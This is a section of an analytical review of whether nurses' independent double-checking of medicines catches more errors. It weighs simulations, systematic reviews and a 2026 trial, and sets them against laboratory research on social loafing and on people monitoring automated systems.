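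The revised checklist was also meant to make the check more independent. Nurses had been looking at the order before the pump, so the designers rearranged the items to make them read the pump first. Detection of programming errors did not improve. It fell from 90% to 80%, but the difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the confirmation bias, because a nurse who had just copied a wrong rate from the pump now expected to see that rate in the order. This fits the view of Pfeiffer and colleagues that no comparison can be fully independent.

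Pfeiffer and colleagues also use the difference between comparing and judging to explain the Douglass results. A nurse can find a wrong vial by comparing the label with the order, but finding a dose that is wrong for the patient's weight requires professional knowledge. They suspect that people find it hard to switch from mechanical comparison to critical thinking partway through a check. Yet nurses in the Swiss chemotherapy checks used this kind of judgement to find half of the problems they identified. Perhaps they did better because they knew the patients and the treatment plans, whereas nurses in a simulation have never met the patient.

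A more recent simulation shows that pairs may do little checking even in a training session about it. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, trained 86 pairs of staff in the geriatric department of Lausanne University Hospital, where an independent double check is compulsory for opioids. Each pair had to prepare and give a small oral dose of morphine in a room with four planted errors and four other hazards, such as a syringe meant for injections. Between 55% and 63% of pairs found each error. Almost all measured the right volume, but 7% injected the oral medicine under the skin.

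The assessors also scored seven parts of the double check, and the median pair performed one. Just under half checked the dose, 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% checked the route. Since 52 pairs noticed the wrong wristband but only 21 checked identity during the double check, at least 31 pairs must have noticed it at another point. The training had no single-check group, so it cannot show whether the second person helped. One of the seven parts was speaking clearly and aloud, which is hard to do without the checkers influencing each other.

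The physicians in Lausanne were paired with each other, and they missed different things from the nurses and healthcare assistants. The physicians found the patient's documented allergy more often (75% against 47%) but chose the correct syringe less often (33% against 77%). This difference, together with the algebra of dependent misses, suggests that a mixed pair might catch more than two people from the same profession, but Hannou and colleagues did not test mixed pairs.

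### What simulation gains and loses

Researchers who run a simulation know how many errors there are to find, can give everyone the same error, and can let it go undetected without hurting anybody. Berdot and Sabatier, in *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, add that hospitals can test a change this way before introducing it, though they want larger studies than the one by Douglass and colleagues. Simulations can also take place outside a laboratory, as in *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, where on-duty nurses and midwives prepared a mock infusion in their own clinical areas, with the usual pressures and distractions.

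Even realistic ward simulations don't reproduce the rarity of errors. In Toronto, each set of 70 pump checks contained 130 planted errors, nearly two per pump. In Lausanne, a single dose of morphine came with eight traps. The Swiss chemotherapy nurses, by contrast, found a problem in only about one check in 31. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, because after a long run of clean checks they look less thoroughly and need stronger evidence before they call something wrong.

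Using two checkers magnifies this effect. Suppose a nurse misses 20% of errors in a simulation full of them and 50% on a ward where they are rare. Even if two nurses' misses are independent, the share of errors both miss rises from 4% in the simulation to 25% on the ward. Rarity probably also makes their misses less independent. Nurses in a simulation soon learn not to trust each other's work, but a ward nurse whose colleague has been right hundreds of times has good reason to trust the next syringe.

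In Toronto, the researchers also gave the planted errors straight to the second checker, whereas on a ward the first checker would already have removed many of the easier ones. The Toronto detection rates show how well a nurse finds errors in general, and the rate for errors that had survived a careful first check would probably be lower.

For these reasons, a high detection rate in a simulation is weaker evidence about real wards than a low one. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs in the Douglass simulation missed a wrong dose under conditions that should have made them suspicious. The comparison does not always hold, because artificial conditions can also hide errors. For example, a nurse who notices an odd detail on a mannequin's wristband may take it for a flaw in the set-up.

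### Two reviews and a reply

The first systematic review, by Alsulami and colleagues, covered research up to October 2010 and found 16 studies. Most of them collected staff opinions. Only three were purely quantitative: the New South Wales trial, the Toronto simulation and an analysis of error reports from a Glasgow children's hospital. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to support or refute double-checking.

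In a 2013 briefing, Ramasamy and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from much the same material, writing that selective, independent double-checking in high-risk situations had been shown to reduce errors. But their only quantitative comparison of one nurse with two was the New South Wales trial, which did not test selective checking and covered only ordinary medicines. Johanna Westbrook co-authored both that briefing and the much more sceptical Koyama review six years later.

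Koyama and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2018 and found 13 studies. They rated three as good, which required direct observation of both the checks and the errors. Those three were the Derby study, which had no single-checked group, the Finnish ward study by Härkänen and colleagues, and the Douglass simulation. Neither hospital trial was rated good. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks, and none measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues call the evidence insufficient in their summary, but in their conclusion they make the stronger claim of a general "absence of effectiveness" in reducing errors and harm.

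ISMP replied in September 2019 that weak evidence for double-checking does not show that it has no benefit, and that hospitals should keep independent double checks for selected high-alert medications. The first point is right, because studies that are too small or count errors badly cannot show that the practice fails, and those that did not measure harm cannot show that it leaves harm unchanged. The review also somewhat understated the evidence for double-checking. It described the Douglass simulation as showing no significant association, despite the result for the wrong vial, and did not include Alsulami's paediatric simulation.

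But ISMP also made a stronger claim, that all seven studies comparing double with single checks found fewer errors with double checks. Such agreement would be impressive even if every study were weak, because if double-checking did nothing and the studies were unbiased, the chance of all seven finding fewer errors with it would be 1 in 128. Four of the seven are the studies by Kruse, Modic, Douglass and Härkänen. The others are a study of a policy change at an Australian hospital (Jarman and colleagues, 2002), observations in 12 rural American hospitals (Cochran and colleagues, 2016) and a project to enforce double checks of infusions for children having scans (Subramanyam and colleagues, 2016).

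| Study | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kruse and colleagues | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses, 2.98 with one | For double-checking |
| Modic and colleagues | Odds ratio 0.85 (0.59 to 1.21) | For, but not significant |
| Douglass and colleagues | Pairs found both planted errors more often | For, significant for one error |
| Härkänen and colleagues | Odds ratio 0.44 (0.27 to 0.72) | For |
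| Jarman and colleagues | Four incident reports in one seven-month period, five in the other | Unclear |
| Cochran and colleagues | 9 of 10 errors reached patients with double checks, 16 of 23 with single checks | Against, with tiny numbers |
| Subramanyam and colleagues | Intercepted errors fell from four a month to one | Unclear |

This comparison does not support the claim. For the Australian hospital, Koyama and colleagues report four errors with double-checking and five without, while Alsulami and colleagues report five with and four without. In the rural hospitals, a larger share of errors got through when nurses double-checked. The fall in intercepted errors in the scanning project could mean that staff made fewer mistakes or that they caught fewer. Westbrook and colleagues likewise count only two positive results among the five weaker studies. Four of the seven results favour double-checking,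 but each of the four has a flaw that could have produced or enlarged the difference.

ISMP's argument for limiting checks to high-alert medications is better. Koyama and colleagues reason that only about 1% to 4% of administration errors cause harm, so even an effective check may prevent little of it. At the New South Wales rate of 20 nursing hours per avoided error, preventing one case of harm would take 500 to 2,000 hours. If a fifth of the errors with a drug caused harm, it would take 100 hours. These figures are unreliable because the New South Wales trial undercounted errors, but they show why it makes sense to reserve checks for the most dangerous drugs. The comparison assumes that a check catches as many errors with heparin as with a laxative, and the only hospital trial on a high-alert drug was too imprecise to show whether that is true.

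ISMP also limits its case to checks that staff carry out properly, which makes it hard to test against any of these studies. The researchers mostly measured whatever nurses did when a policy required them to double-check, and on the Sydney wards that was almost never an independent check. The disappointing results still matter to a hospital deciding on a policy, because it needs to know the effect of what its nurses will really do. But they are much weaker evidence about whether two separate checks would work if nurses made them. To test that, researchers had to make nurses check separately, which they first did in the trial reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in 2026.

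## The 2026 trial of enforced independence

Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues published this trial in March 2026. Some of them had written a briefing for the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care in 2021. Johnson (2026) notes in *On the Radar Issue 737* that the briefing included a call for better studies of whether, and when, targeted double-checking reduces errors. The trial partly answers that question for nurses who actually checked separately in a simulation.

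The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. The nurses gave sets of medicines that contained planted errors. They did this under both single-checking and independent double-checking, in which each nurse separately went through the five rights.

The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the medication sets. The same nurses worked in both conditions, so neither method could look better just because it had better nurses. Randomising the sets also avoided the main flaw in the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, where one group handled insulin and the other midazolam. But blinding was impossible because a nurse has to know whether a colleague will check the same dose, and nurses with a strong opinion about double-checking may have tried harder in one condition.

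### Detection with one nurse and with two

Across 1,160 doses the nurses had 640 chances to detect an error, and they detected 72.2%.

| | Single check (95% interval) | Independent double check (95% interval) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% (60.9 to 71.4) | 77.7% (72.9 to 81.9) | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% (56.5 to 69.4) | 82.5% (77.0 to 86.8) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
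| Under five years' experience | 73.0% (63.6 to 80.7) | 67.0% (57.3 to 75.4) | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

The ratio is the detection rate with a double check divided by the rate with a single check, after adjustment for other factors. For all nurses the raw percentages give a ratio of 1.17, and the adjustment reduces it to 1.11. (The raw gap also happens to be about 11 percentage points, which makes the two figures easy to confuse.)

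A ratio of detection rates understates the benefit to patients, who are affected only by the errors that get through. Out of 100 errors, a single nurse missed about 34 and a pair missed about 22, a third fewer. Applying the adjusted ratio to the single-check detection rate gives about 26 missed by a pair, or roughly a fifth fewer. Either reduction would be worthwhile with a drug like heparin.

The overall result is hard to reconcile with Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids*, which announces a grant to Westbrook for replacing routine double checks with better single ones and describes double-checking as a procedure that "does not improve the detection of errors". The university is referring to nurses who verify doses jointly, and the Sydney observations give its claim some support for that practice. But independent double checks did improve error detection,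 at least in this simulation.

The trial compared two separate checkers with a single checker. Westbrook calls it the first to test whether independence improves error detection, but it had no third condition in which two nurses did a primed check, so the gain could come mostly from having a second nurse rather than from independence. Hospitals already use primed checks, and if those catch as many errors as separate checks, hospitals have no reason to enforce separation.

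Independent double checks took 4.96 minutes longer per medication set than single checks (95% interval 2.10 to 7.83). On the Sydney wards, observers timed how long the second nurse spent on one check, so their figure of 6.4 minutes is not comparable with this one.

### Why experience mattered

All of the measured gain came from experienced nurses, who missed 17.5% of errors when working in pairs and 36.8% when working alone. Early-career nurses did slightly worse with the double check, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

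Judging from the percentages, early-career nurses had only about 200 of the 640 chances to detect an error, or about 100 under each condition. With so few, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit for them, and the interval around their adjusted ratio extends to an 11% improvement.

But the two groups probably do differ. The ratio of 1.26 to 0.98 is 1.29, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.07 to 1.54 if the groups are treated as separate samples. Still, the comparison by experience was a secondary analysis, and the researchers could have chosen several cutoffs other than five years. Hospitals would be unwise to base a staffing policy on the result before someone replicates it.

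The early-career nurses also found more errors alone than the experienced nurses did, 73.0% against 63.2%. Westbrook describes this difference as significant. The raw difference of 9.8 points is not quite significant, with an interval from about −1 to 21, so the adjustments presumably strengthened it. Experienced nurses may have found fewer errors because they have had longer to get used to checking. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, the protocol for a British study, describe checking as demanding but highly repetitive, so that nurses come to do it automatically and pay less attention.

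If experienced nurses are poor solo checkers, a second nurse has more errors left to find, which would explain some of their larger gain but can't explain most of it. Even if both groups really detect 66.3% of errors alone and the gap between their solo results was luck, the experienced pairs would still have gained 16 points from the double check, and the early-career pairs less than one.

Working in pairs therefore seems to have gone worse for the early-career nurses, and the reason may depend on who checked with whom. Two junior nurses may share the same gaps in knowledge. A junior paired with a senior may assume that the senior would have noticed any problem, and Fylan and colleagues list deference to authority as one reason double-checking fails. A hospital could address the shared gaps by pairing juniors with seniors, but that would make the problem of deference worse.

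### How much the nurses' misses overlapped

The trial's percentages also allow a rough estimate of the conditional miss probability, which the ward studies could not supply. The estimate is this report's own, not the trial's, and assumes that a pair detects an error whenever either nurse does.

A nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, and a pair missed 22.3%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, a pair would have missed 0.337², or 11.4%, about half as many. If the first checker did as well as a nurse alone, the second caught only 34% of the errors the first had missed (1 − 22.3 ÷ 33.7), whereas a nurse alone caught 66% of all errors.

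On Swain and Guttmann's scale of dependence, the "high" level gives (1 + 0.337)/2, or 67%. The agreement is this close partly by luck. Sampling error alone puts the conditional miss probability between about 51% and 85%, and using the adjusted ratio instead of the raw percentages raises the estimate to 78%. But even the bottom of that range is well above the 34% expected if the nurses' misses were independent, so their misses overlapped a great deal even though they worked separately.

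The same calculation gives very different answers for the two groups:

| | All nurses | Experienced | Early-career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss probability of one nurse alone | 33.7% | 36.8% | 27.0% |
| Pairs' detection if misses were independent | 88.6% | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Pairs' actual detection | 77.7% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Conditional miss probability, if the first checker did as well as alone | 66% | 48% | 122% |

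For experienced nurses, 48% is close to the 46% expected at the "moderate" level. Their results are also compatible with full independence, which predicts a detection rate of 86.5%, because the interval around their actual rate extends to 86.8%. Experienced nurses who really check separately may come fairly close to the detection rate that follows from the multiplication argument.

The 122% for early-career nurses is impossible, since a second checker can't miss more than all of the errors that the first missed. Even if the second checker missed every one of those errors, early-career pairs would have caught 73.0% of errors, the same as a nurse working alone, but they caught 67.0%. The shortfall could be due to sampling error, or the first checkers may have done worse than they would have done alone.

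### Direct evidence that first checkers relax

The researchers tested this by comparing each nurse's detection rate when single-checking with the rate as first checker in a pair. The first checker in an independent double check has the same job as a nurse working alone, since nobody has yet passed on any information or removed any errors. The only difference is that the first checker knows a colleague will check the dose afterwards.

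Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as first checkers who knew that someone would check after them (73% versus roughly 58%). The second checker raised the pair's total to 67%. The pair spent more time than one early-career nurse checking alone but detected no more errors.

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues interpret the drop as social loafing. This fits laboratory work, summarised in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, in which people cross-checked an automated system less often in a team of two than alone. But the trial measured detection, and a first checker can detect fewer errors without making less effort. A junior nurse who half-suspects that a dose is wrong may say nothing and leave a colleague to raise the problem. That nurse would need encouragement to speak up, and a reminder to concentrate would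 do little good.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. With about 100 chances in each role, a difference of 15 points has a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 points. This calculation assumes the chances were unrelated, but each nurse had several, so the true uncertainty may be larger or smaller.

Pairs of nurses detected more of the planted errors in the trial than single nurses did, 77.7% against 66.3%. Westbrook's own article about the trial is easy to misread on this point, because it reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. The 10% makes sense only as a statement about an individual member of the pair, presumably the first checker, since that is how the researchers measured loafing.

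If the 10% is the average for all first checkers, the experienced ones hardly relaxed. A drop of 10% would take the average first checker from 66.3% to about 60%. Early-career nurses, who were at 58% and had just under a third of the chances, account for much of that fall. That leaves experienced first checkers at about 60%, compared with 63% when alone. This inference is rough because the figures are rounded, but it fits the experienced nurses' good results in pairs.

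### Why the totals cannot separate loafing from shared blind spots

The estimates of dependence are lower if first checkers are relaxed. If they miss 40% of errors instead of 34%, the second checker faces more errors, including some easy ones. Since both checkers together missed 22.3% of all errors, the second missed 55% of those the first had missed. For experienced nurses, the second checker's estimated miss rate falls from 48% to about 44%. For early-career nurses, it falls from an impossible 122% to 78%, which is still poor for people who miss only 27% when alone.

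The second checkers may have done so badly because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) lists several causes of overlapping misses. The trial removed one of these, priming, but left another, because both nurses still had the same vial in front of them.

Shared difficulty alone could produce the overall totals, without any nurse relaxing. Suppose that no nurse could detect a fifth of the planted errors, and that nurses missed 17% of the rest, independently of each other. One nurse would then miss 34% of all errors and two would miss 22%, as in the trial. An undetectable fifth is plausible, since none of the nurses in the Toronto simulation found a clinically inappropriate order.

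The other possibility is that the second checker relaxes too. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a check that is independent and one that is cognitively active, and a hospital can enforce only independence. A nurse can check the syringe against the chart alone, hear nothing from the first checker, and still pay little attention. The comparison between nurses working alone and nurses acting as first checkers doesn't measure how hard the second checkers tried.

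Four different accounts lead to the same total:

| What happened | First checker misses | Second checker misses, of those | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody relaxed, but a fifth of errors were invisible to everyone | 34% | 66% | 22% |
| Only the second checker relaxed, and misses were independent | 34% | 66% | 22% |
| Both relaxed equally, and misses were independent | 47% | 47% | 22% |
| The first checker relaxed by a tenth, and the second relaxed or shared the first's blind spots | 40% | 55% | 22% |

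The direct measurement of first checkers counts slightly against the first two rows, where they do as well as nurses checking alone. First checkers detected 10% fewer errors overall, but a drop that small could be due to chance. The third row would require a drop of about a fifth, twice what Westbrook gives. The last row fits best, but it doesn't explain why the second checker missed so much.

Researchers could tell the first two rows apart by looking at the errors that the first checker caught. In an independent double check, the second checker examines those doses too, without knowing what the first found. If everyone has the same blind spots, a second checker who is paying attention will catch about 83% of the errors that the first caught but only 34% of those the first missed. If the second checker has merely relaxed, the figure will be about 34% for both. Researchers would need to record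 which checker found which error, because the pairs' total score doesn't show this.

Before trying to improve its checks, a hospital would need to know why they miss errors. If both nurses are unable to see the same errors, making them try harder will achieve little, and the hospital needs a different kind of check. If the second nurse is putting in too little effort, the hospital could keep the same two people and try to make each of them feel responsible for the result.

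Early-career pairs detected only 67% of errors, which is too low to be explained by both nurses relaxing as much as the first checkers measurably did. If each nurse had detected 58% and their misses had been independent, the pair would have detected 82%. The second checkers must have relaxed much more than the first or missed many of the same errors, unless the small sample exaggerated the shortfall.

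### From the simulation to a ward

The nurses had 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses, more than one for every two doses. As in other simulations, such frequent errors probably kept them unusually alert, and may also have reduced social loafing. A first checker who hasn't seen an error for a month can more easily rely on a colleague to check the next dose than one who has just found two errors in a row.

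The comparison between one nurse and two should carry over to a ward better than the percentages, because both conditions had many errors. But the benefit of the second nurse could be smaller on a ward if first checkers relax more there. All 82 nurses also came from two children's hospitals, where staff are used to double-checking most medicines. Nurses who have always checked alone might be less inclined to rely on a colleague, or worse at using one.

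According to Johnson, the researchers conclude that independent double-checking "may be unsuitable as a universal safety strategy". The trial supports this conclusion, because double-checking took extra time and showed no clear benefit for early-career nurses. The results for experienced pairs are the best evidence so far for a narrower policy in which two experienced nurses separately check a few very dangerous drugs.

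Nurses may be unable to follow such a policy. Those in the trial overwhelmingly told the researchers that independent double checks were not feasible on busy wards and did not reflect how they normally worked. They had just spent two hours in sessions set up for the purpose, where a colleague was always available, whereas on a ward the second nurse has to leave another patient to do the check.

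## Laboratory studies of shared responsibility: why checkers relax

Early-career nurses in the 2026 trial found fewer errors when they knew a colleague would check after them. A drop of this kind first appeared in an experiment by Ringelmann, who asked workers to pull on a rope as hard as they could. One person pulled with 63 kg on average, three together with 160 kg, and eight with 248 kg, about half the combined pull of eight people working separately.

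Some of that loss is poor coordination, because people in a group pull at slightly different moments and in different directions. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) describes how Ingham and colleagues removed this problem in 1974 by having blindfolded volunteers pull alone while believing that others were pulling too. The volunteers still managed only 90% of their solo force when they thought they had one partner, and 85% when they thought they had more.

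Latane and colleagues tested the same idea with noise. Students who clapped and shouted in pairs each produced 71% of the sound pressure they produced alone, and those in groups of six produced 40%. In a second experiment, 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a crowd, so a student shouting alone could believe that five others were shouting too. Students still made less effort when they only believed they were in a group, and the researchers called this part of the loss social loafing.

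A second checker, however, adds much less than a second person pulling a rope. Efforts on a rope add up, so two people who each slacken by 7%, as Ringelmann's pairs did, still pull nearly twice as hard as one. In a double check, the second person helps only by catching errors that the first missed, and a modest drop in effort can cancel that benefit.

### When people loaf and when they try harder

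The most influential explanation is the Collective Effort Model, which Karau and Williams published in 1993. According to the model, people work hard on a shared task if they expect their effort to improve the group's result and the result to bring them something they value. Loafing should therefore be worse when nobody can tell who did what, when a partner is already doing well, or when two people's contributions duplicate each other. But if the task matters and the partner seems weak, people may work harder than they would alone, which psychologists call social compensation.

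A double check meets several of the conditions for social loafing. The second person's work duplicates the first's by design, and the partner is usually a competent colleague. The two signatures identify the checkers but don't show how carefully either one checked.

### Sharing the watch over an automated process

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin built a task much closer to checking. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a version in which 36 people, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant control room for about 48 minutes. They did mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. The software recorded every click, so the researchers could see whether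 someone had checked at all.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or to share the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation. Partners could not talk or see each other's screens, and they knew that only the team's performance would count. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much participants checked it, not whether they would catch a failure.

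| | Full cross-checks, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |

Each partner checked about a quarter less than a person working alone. The difference was significant (p = 0.03), and working condition accounted for about 13% of the variation between participants. The difference grew over time, as people working alone checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less.

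Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing fully cancelled the benefit of the second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not significant (p = 0.18). The averages suggest a smaller loss. Two people who each independently checked 78% of the diagnoses would together have covered 95%. The pairs covered 87%, so they achieved about half of the possible gain. With 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of that size.

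The lapses of these pairs also overlapped less than those of the nurses in the 2026 trial. If two people each independently check a random 59% of cases, together they will cover about 83%, and the real pairs did slightly better. Their shortfall came from checking less, with no sign that both partners tended to skip the same cases. But this measures only whether anyone opened the readings, and two people can open the same readings and both overlook the same fault.

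It is also possible that participants with a partner moved their effort to the two tasks they did not share. That would still be loafing by the usual definition, but a fairly sensible response to having too much to do. A nurse with five other patients faces a similar choice. The researchers recorded performance on the unshared tasks but did not report it.

### What individual feedback changed

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured detection in two experiments with a similar task. Some participants worked alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team. A third group also had partners but expected individual feedback after the experiment.

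Participants who shared the task without expecting individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even their combined score was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as teams they did better than one person.

How much loafing it takes to cancel the benefit of a second checker depends on how good one checker is. Suppose a person alone misses a share *m* of errors, both partners' detection falls by the same fraction, and their misses are statistically independent. The pair then does no better than one person once that fraction reaches √*m* / (1 + √*m*):

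| Share of errors a person misses alone | Fall in each partner's detection that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 11% | 25% |
| 34% | 37% |

The more failures people find when working alone, the less each person's detection rate has to fall to cancel the benefit of adding a second person. A 25% fall would cancel it only if people working alone found about 89% of the failures or more. If they found fewer, Cymek's partners must have missed many of the same failures, or the teams had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

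The last row shows the miss rate of single nurses in the 2026 trial. First checkers in that trial found about 10% fewer errors than nurses working alone. That is well below 37%, so a 10% drop from loafing would reduce the benefit of a second nurse but not remove it.

Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel had already found the same effect of feedback in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), where people who expected individual feedback loafed less. Loafers in that study were also more likely to miss an unexpected failure. However, both feedback results come from the same research group and much the same task, and participants expected feedback only once, at the end of a short session. The studies don't show whether the promise of feedback would still reduce loafing after months on a ward.

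### Checking one after the other

Nurses usually check in turn, and Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 by having two people inspect the quality of simulated chemical products. The second person could see the first's verdicts in one condition but not in the other.

Only the second checker loafed, and only when the partner's verdicts were visible. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later paper from the Berlin group, explains that these second checkers learned that their partner made almost no mistakes. They then checked less and less often, and missed more of the partner's missed defects than people inspecting alone did. When second checkers could not see the verdicts, they did not loaf, and the team's performance was close to perfect.

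The second checkers' behaviour is understandable, because a second check takes a lot of effort for each new defect it finds. Suppose one product in ten is defective and the first inspector misses one defect in 50. A person inspecting alone would find a defect in about one product in ten, but a second checker who can see the first inspector's verdicts would find a new one in only one product in 500. The simulations with nurses also suggested that people are worse at spotting what they rarely see.

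Hiding the first checker's verdicts from the second solves both problems, but only because the rejected products stay in the batch, so the second checker still encounters every defect. On a ward, a nurse who notices a wrong dose will normally correct it before calling a colleague. Even if the two work strictly apart, the colleague sees mostly correct syringes and soon learns to expect them. The Berlin result therefore supports keeping the first nurse's conclusions from the second, but a hospital should not expect near-perfect detection from doing so.

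Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, describes an experiment in which Conte and Jacobs (1997) asked students to check transcripts containing 12 planted errors. Students made more mistakes when they believed they had a reliable partner than when they worked alone or had a less reliable one. They also loafed less if the researchers could identify their work.

Bertović then looked for the same effects among people who inspect materials for hidden flaws, but did not find them. In the first experiment, 23 trainees and six researchers examined 20 ultrasound images of parts of a canister for spent nuclear fuel. Each did the task twice, once alone and once believing that a partner would repeat it afterwards. The number of flaws they found and the accuracy of their measurements did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

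This is the best evidence against loafing by first checkers, but it has two weaknesses. Participants missed only about one flaw in 37, so the task may have been easy enough to do well with less effort. The researchers also promised anonymity in both conditions. If people loaf because nobody can trace their work, those working alone had almost as much reason to loaf as those with partners, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the loafing.

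In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report that they believed another inspector had written. Those who were told the inspector was highly experienced did better than those who were told nothing, the opposite of what Bertović expected. Perhaps they took more care over the work of somebody they respected. Everyone in the comparison was a second checker, so the result doesn't show whether second checkers do worse than people working alone. It suggests, though, that a partner's reputation doesn't necessarily have the same effect as a long run of correct verdicts.

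### Two-person checks in other industries

Hospitals borrowed the double check partly from aviation and other dangerous industries. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched six databases for quantitative studies outside health care and found nine. Two concerned aviation, three concerned tasks in chemical manufacturing, and four were psychological studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of these studies.

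British researchers who want hospitals to give up routine double checks already cite this review, as Fylan and colleagues do in their study protocol, but it deserves some caution. Most of the nine studies were only of fair quality, and four did not involve an industrial task. The chemical studies may well include some of the Berlin experiments, which test students on a simulated chemical plant. If so, those experiments do not separately confirm the results above. The nine studies failed to show an advantage, but they may have been too small to show one, as the 2016 experiment probably was.

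The review establishes that the industries had little evidence to offer. Watson and Sides, who advise high-hazard companies on checking, likewise remark in *Check Mate* that confidence in two-person checks persists without much evidence for them.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The 2026 nurse trial lacked this comparison, and the result gives some reason to think that separation itself helps. The experiment doesn't show whether pairs who check together are still more accurate than one person, which matters to hospitals where nearly all double checks are done together.

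The rail participants were also more accurate when matching information than when analysing it. Interruptions made no measurable difference, unlike in observations on hospital wards.

### Three ways to miss an error

A second check may also fail for reasons other than loafing. Confirmation bias makes a checker see the expected number. Toft and Mascie-Taylor argued in 2005 that people who constantly do verbal checks, in which one person reads out an item and the other confirms it, can slip into "involuntary automaticity". These checkers carry out the whole procedure and believe they are concentrating, but give each item only superficial attention. Heavy workloads, tight time limits and stress make this more likely.

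The evidence for involuntary automaticity is much thinner than for loafing, because it comes from accident analyses rather than experiments. *Involuntary automaticity* (Toft and Gooderham, 2009) discusses a 15-year-old in Glasgow who received 19 radiotherapy overdoses in a row. Toft and Gooderham thought the working conditions resembled those that produce automaticity, but the official investigators had avoided speculating about psychology. After an accident, it is very hard to tell whether somebody was inattentive, biased or not trying.

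The distinction affects who deserves blame. Toft and Gooderham argue that if staff have warned a manager about such conditions and nothing changes, the manager should answer for a missed error. It also affects the remedy, since each explanation predicts something different:

| | Reduced effort | Confirmation bias | Automatic routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker does | Skips steps, or does them with less care | Does every step, but reads in the expected value | Does every step, with little attention |
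| Does it affect someone checking alone? | No | Yes, if something has created an expectation | Yes |
| Which errors get through | Any kind | Those hidden by the expectation | Any kind, and more of them as the task becomes familiar |
| What should improve detection | Individual feedback | Withholding the first checker's result | A change of routine, or less time pressure |

To distinguish reduced effort, confirmation bias and automatic routine, researchers would need to record what each checker looked at as well as what each one found. A checker who never opened the order has reduced their effort. If a checker read everything and missed only errors that agreed with a colleague's remark, confirmation bias is the likely cause. If a checker missed errors of every kind, and missed more with repetition even when working alone, that would suggest the check had become automatic.

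People can reduce their mental effort while their eyes and hands carry on as before. When the Berlin group gave volunteers a robot as a partner, the volunteers searched as thoroughly as people working alone but found fewer defects. They may have been loafing, or their checking may have become automatic. Promising half of the checkers individual feedback would help to separate these explanations. It should restore detection if they had stopped trying, but should do much less if they sincerely believed they were paying attention.

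The Berlin monitoring experiments are fairly good evidence that people put in less effort when they share responsibility. Participants with partners opened fewer readings than those working alone, but their checking increased again when they expected feedback. Neither confirmation bias nor routine explains these differences, since all participants saw the same automated diagnoses and had practised equally.

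The studies of nurses contain hints of loafing, confirmation bias and automatic routine. First checkers in the 2026 trial had heard nothing from a colleague, so confirmation bias is unlikely to explain why they did worse than nurses working alone. The Toronto nurses who copied a wrong infusion rate and then expected to see it in the order clearly showed that bias. The experienced nurses who found fewer errors than their juniors when working alone had no colleague to rely on, which fits automatic routine better than loafing.

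An independent double check is designed mainly to prevent confirmation bias. It keeps the first nurse from influencing what the second expects to find, but each nurse can still rely on the other and become less attentive as the task becomes routine. This may be why separate checkers in the 2026 trial did better than one nurse, but much less well than would be expected if their errors were independent.

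### Are student volunteers like nurses?

The Collective Effort Model predicts that people loaf less when the result matters to them, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much checkers relax. The Berlin volunteers in 2016 were in their twenties, had never done the task before, and received 15 euros or course credit. No one would suffer if they missed a fault, whereas nurses are responsible for a real patient and can lose their livelihood over a mistake. Bertović's trainees, who heard at the start that the work concerned the safe disposal of nuclear waste, fit the model's prediction.

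There are also reasons to expect more loafing on a ward. Volunteers know researchers are watching them, and they work on a new task for only an hour or two. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Linda Onnasch, who co-wrote the Berlin group's robot study, says motivation tends to fall much further in long shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback, and Cymek calls for field tests with skilled workers. Volunteers have also known their partners for only a few minutes, whereas a nurse may have trusted the same colleague for years.

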